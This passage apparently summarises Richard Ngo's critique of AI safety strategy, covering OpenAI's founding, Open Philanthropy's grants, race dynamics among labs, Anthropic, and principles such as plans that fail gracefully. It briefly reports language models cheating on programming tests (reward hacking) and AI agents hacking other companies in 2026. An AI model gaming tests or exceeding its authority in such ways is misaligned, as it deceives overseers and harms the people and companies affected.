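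Both complaints can be true, because people in a small circle can still look for approval from outside it. Either way, they are relying on someone else's judgement. A commenter on Ngo's essay gave the recent example of many junior researchers who took up the study of safeguards against misaligned AI without understanding Redwood's reasons for studying them. Small grants and training programmes had encouraged these researchers to start experiments almost at once, when they might have done better to spend several weeks reading first.

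### Was there a better route?

Another possibility is that advancing AI was easier than aligning it. In that case, anything that drew attention to powerful AI was likely to do more to speed up its development than to make it safe. A commenter who suggested this to Ngo added that, if so, it isn't clear anyone made a mistake, because there may have been no better option.

The difference in results is weak evidence about difficulty, because far fewer people worked on alignment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) accepted an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with at least 100,000 people in machine learning. With so few researchers, alignment could have lagged behind even if it was the easier problem.

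Some researchers have come to think alignment is easier than they had feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Both reached these views before AI agents hacked other companies in the summer of 2026. The article also says that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

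Even if alignment is much harder, the difficulty excuses only people who had no other option. A researcher who couldn't solve alignment could still decline to help build more powerful AI, and a funder could decline to pay for it.

### "It will happen anyway"

Many people thought that declining to take part would make no difference. Ngo says people "jump down the slippery slope" when they treat an outcome as inevitable and their own part in it as negligible, and so help to bring it about. His main example is Altman's email to Elon Musk proposing what became OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. A commenter doubted that this was a mistake in reasoning and thought Altman had simply seen a chance to gain power.

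Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is a clearer case. The grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. But TechCrunch later reported that OpenAI had received $133 million in donations, which would make Open Philanthropy's share 23%. Open Philanthropy may not have been able to foresee the shortfall in 2017, so the mistake counts more heavily in a score based on what happened than in one based on what could be known at the time.

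People can also underestimate their power because they consider only one decision at a time. Suppose three companies each have a chatbot ready, and safety-minded staff at each could persuade their company to hold it back:

| Companies that hold back | Delay before the first release |
|---|---|
| One | 1 month |
| Two | 4 months |
| All three | 18 months |

If each of three companies thinks waiting is worthwhile only for a delay of at least six months, and expects the other two to go ahead, all three will release their chatbots and lose an 18-month delay that they all wanted. Ngo adds that when either of two groups could have caused a harm alone, the existence of the other doesn't excuse either of them.

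The numbers are invented, but the situation resembles that of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in 2022. The example describes today's industry less well. By July 2024 an open model from Meta was almost level with Anthropic's best on one index of AI ability, and a year later xAI had caught up too. If three companies hold back and a fourth does not, the three can delay the technology only by about as long as their lead over the fourth.

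Safety-minded staff also had limited power inside their own companies. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in 2023, most employees supported him and he soon returned. The argument that safety advocates' power was underestimated is therefore strongest for the early years, when a few people and grants could affect who entered the race.

Some people outside AI companies also believe that someone will build superintelligence anyway. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* used this belief to defend MIRI's old plan, arguing that anyone else who built it would probably do no better than the MIRI of 2010, and perhaps much worse.

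### Right about the danger

Safety researchers made poor choices of research, but some of their warnings were right. After attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that speculation about AI was distracting the movement from helping the poor. He now says he was plainly wrong and has much more trust in the people who took AI seriously. He has a stake in the question because he works for Coefficient Giving, but the record supports him on several points. Researchers described reward hacking years before language models began to cheat on programming tests, and they expected AI to become enormously important when most institutions were ignoring it.

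Foreseeing a danger is easier than choosing research to prevent it, because a warning can come true in many ways and the research may help with only some of them. If a neighbour warns a family living by a river that a storm will damage their house, the warning is right whether wind or water does the damage, but the family's flood barriers help only against water.

Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that advanced AI will be dangerous unless someone prevents it. A particular method helps only if the danger also takes the expected form (say 40%), the method is ready in time (50%) and developers use it (50%). The chance of all four is 8%, so the researcher can judge the danger well and still be very likely to choose research that doesn't help.

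A correct warning can also have bad effects. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because of concerns about advanced AI, and many of the people who had raised those concerns thought that was the wrong response.

### What might have helped

Ngo prefers plans that **fail gracefully**, meaning they do little damage if they don't work, and he counts MIRI's Friendly AI plan among them. If MIRI had never found the theory it needed, it would have spent some money and built nothing dangerous. But if it had found the theory, a small team would have gone on to build a superintelligence, and a mistake then could have been catastrophic.

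This standard would have counted against training GPT-3 partly for the sake of safety research, because OpenAI would have had a more powerful model even if the safety research had achieved little. Its researchers could have learned more from smaller models first, though they would have had to wait longer to study behaviour that appears only in large ones.

Ngo also wants people to **state in advance which beliefs a decision rests on**, and to admit when those beliefs prove wrong. He thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance AI capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded properly when the company began advancing them. The statement would have taken Amodei little time, but Anthropic might have lost investors and recruits because of it. Ngo prefers that individuals make such statements, because no particular person is accountable for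 a statement made by a group.

A written standard doesn't bind anyone who can rewrite it, as Anthropic's scaling policy shows. People can also choose principles that suit them. But once a community has adopted a principle, it's easier to notice when someone abandons it than when someone quietly revises a guess about the future.

**Choosing as if others will copy you** would have mattered most for the many safety researchers who joined Anthropic. Each could reasonably think that one more insider would help, but few would have recommended that most of the field's technical talent go to one company. Taken too literally, the rule would prevent useful specialisation by sending every researcher to the same problem. It works better if people ask what everyone with their skills and opportunities should do.

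Following this advice can put researchers at a disadvantage. Jan Kulveit says that in early 2023 ACS, a research group in Prague, had several ideas for making language models more capable, including giving them space to work through problems, but didn't publish them. The group got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money until its funding improved in 2026. Funders could reward such restraint, but one commenter noted that anyone can claim to have held something back. Ngo admits that he can work independently partly because of the money and reputation he gained at OpenAI.

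Finally, funders could **support several approaches at once**. Open Philanthropy did this in 2017, but divided the money very unevenly. An equal split between MIRI, the university groups and OpenAI would have given each about $14.5 million, almost four times what MIRI received. OpenAI would have received less than half of what it did, and Open Philanthropy might have lost its seat on OpenAI's board. MIRI might have spent the extra money on its second programme, which failed.

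Several grants from one funder still depend on that funder's view of the future. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. A second large funder with different beliefs would require more staff and duplicate some effort, but it could support work that the first had wrongly rejected.
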